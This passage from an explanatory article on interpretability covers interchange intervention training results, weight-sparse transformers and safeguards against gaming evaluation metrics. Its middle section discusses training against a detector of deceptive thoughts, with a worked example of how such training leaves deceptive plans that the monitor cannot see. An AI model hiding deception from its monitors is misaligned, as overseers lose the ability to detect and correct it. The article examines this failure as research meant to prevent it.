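| Ordinary, plus classifiers that must read the digits from the aligned places | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Extra examples made by swapping images | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training plus the classifiers | 96.01% | 96.64% |

The classifiers alone didn't help, which fits the point that a network can store a value without using it properly. The gain from interchange training depended on also swapping values between different positions, which built in the assumption that the network should represent a digit in the same way wherever its image is. Without these swaps, IIA was 99.47% on the training data but 16.88% on new combinations. Training had raised the score on the training data almost to its maximum without producing the general mechanism that the score was supposed to measure.

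The results on two language tasks were mixed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA. Training on extra examples also gave perfect answers but a very low IIA, so the model behaved correctly without having the intended structure. On a task of turning commands into movements on a grid, interchange training combined with classifiers raised accuracy on sequences of an unfamiliar length from 5.72% to 25.82%, but IIA was only 8.49%.

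The method requires somebody to know a good algorithm for the task, and for most of what a large language model does, nobody can write one down. Somebody must also decide where in the network each variable should go. In the digit puzzle, placing the variables closer to the output didn't work. Each training example also requires runs on two inputs.

A high IIA after this training is still meaningful if it holds on new inputs and the trained network is the one people will use. It provides little evidence about the network before training. It also covers only the variables in the explanation, unless the training constrains the other parts of the network too, as it did for InterpBench.

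### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach gives the network a simpler structure without choosing an algorithm for it. In November 2025, OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights kept at zero. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If only one in a thousand can be nonzero, each output depends on one input on average, so a person can trace where a value came from.

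On simple tasks, the circuits in these sparse models were smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. However, a sparse model needs far more computation to reach the same performance, and the published models were small. The method also produces an explanation of a new model rather than of the ordinary ones already in use.

A small circuit in a weight-sparse network is partly a result of the sparsity training, so it is less of a discovery about how the network works than a small circuit in an ordinary network would be. A neuron with only three connections can still respond to several unrelated things, so the neurons' meanings and the circuit's effects need separate tests.

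### Whether interpretability measures belong in training

Interchange training and sparsity reward a structure that the researcher has chosen. The most heated argument is about a different use, training a model to stop showing signs of unwanted behaviour, such as deception, that researchers find inside it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known warnings against this.

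Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on its method or on the technique used to analyse that method. People use that technique to find out when something is wrong, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

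Suppose that ten of every hundred plans a model considers are deceptive, and that a detector catches nine of the ten. If training removes exactly those nine, the model is less deceptive, with only one deceptive plan left. But the detector misses that plan, so a lack of detections no longer gives any information about whether the model is being deceptive. Training could also do worse by creating new deceptive plans that the detector misses.

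Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with both warnings for language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he defends using interpretability in training for a different design, modelled on the brain. People feel compassion for a distant friend they believe is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world. Byrnes counts this as a form of interpretability in training, and it hasn't made people unable to notice suffering.

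He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, desires are a linear function of beliefs:

value of a plan = w · b

where b represents the beliefs involved in the plan and w is a learned set of weights. The detector reads b, but its output affects only the reward, and the reward updates only w. Beliefs change by learning to predict the world. No gradient from the detector reaches the thing that it reads, so training doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form that the detector can't recognise. In a language model, the same weights produce both the thoughts and the behaviour, and the gradient changes all of them.

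In February 2026, Byrnes added a correction that narrows the claim. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the alarm. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system tries it by chance, the lack of a penalty will make the system more likely to repeat it. A partly hidden plan could also earn a partial reward and lead the system step by step to a fully hidden one. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than training a language model this way, and presents it as a direction for research.

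In the discussion, one reader asked whether the brain's version works only because an accurate model of other people is useful for many things. Byrnes replied that this doesn't address the failure, because the accurate model can survive while its connection to the reward weakens. He thinks this happens often in people. Another reader suggested applying the detector's updates only to the parameters that hold a neural network's desires, but conceded that such parameters may not exist.

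The two sides therefore agree about current language models more than the titles suggest. The main question is whether training can keep the score from changing what it measures. Searching for a decomposition leaves the network's weights fixed and changes only the proposal about them, so the network can't learn to evade a decomposition that plays no part in its training. Interchange training does let the score change the network, but it trains the network to use a named variable in a stated way, which is harder to fake than a monitor detecting nothing. The warning still applies to anything the swaps don't test, so an audit of the trained network should use other measures.

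### Safeguards

No single check catches all of these failures.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measures kept out of training | Gains on one test that make other things worse | Faults that don't affect the extra measures |
| Fresh inputs | Memorised answers | A private code that works on any input |
| The same search on an untrained network | Scores that come from the search or the architecture | A wrong explanation that still beats the baseline |
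| A limit on the search | Lucky candidates and overly powerful maps | Faults that appear early in training |
| Several runs | Parts that depend on the random starting point | Mistakes that every run makes |

Like readability, accuracy in reproducing the network's internal activations is worth keeping out of training. Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally train their decomposition to reproduce these activations, but its mean squared error on them was still only 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version trained to do so. A measure stops being an independent check once researchers use it to choose between runs, since they are then optimising it by hand. It is therefore sensible to keep at least one measure unused until all the choices are final.

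Choosing fresh inputs requires as much care here as choosing new names did for indirect object identification. New combinations of digits exposed the failure behind the IIA of 99.47%, but new images of familiar combinations might not have. Testing written explanations requires checking whether their claims are true, as well as using new inputs.

The search on an untrained network has to be as thorough as the search on the real one, with the same map size, number of steps and number of attempts. Otherwise, the real network may score better only because the researchers searched it more thoroughly. Natural language autoencoders also need a second baseline, a model that sees the surrounding text but not the activation.

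Limiting the search matters even when no candidate exploits a flaw in the score. Suppose twenty candidates are equally good and random error moves each score by about 0.02. The highest score will typically be about 0.04 above the candidate's true value. Scoring that candidate again on fresh data removes this bias. Training time should also be limited, because long training worsened results on some of the auditing tests for NLAs. The decision to stop should be based on a test that isn't part of the reward.

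Comparing several runs shows how much the loss determines the resulting decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues used average cosine similarity to compare runs of their own method, and did the same for transcoders.

| Transcoder | Trained to copy layers | Trained on the final output |
|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Training on the final output made the runs agree much less, probably because layers can compensate for one another's errors in many ways. The read and write directions of the parameter decomposition were only slightly more consistent than the transcoders in the right-hand column. But the most consistent transcoders were also prone to feature splitting. In a small one, 57% of the latents had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in a similar test. Runs can therefore agree because they share a fault. When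 runs disagree, the loss does not determine a single decomposition, and readers cannot see this if a researcher publishes only the best run.
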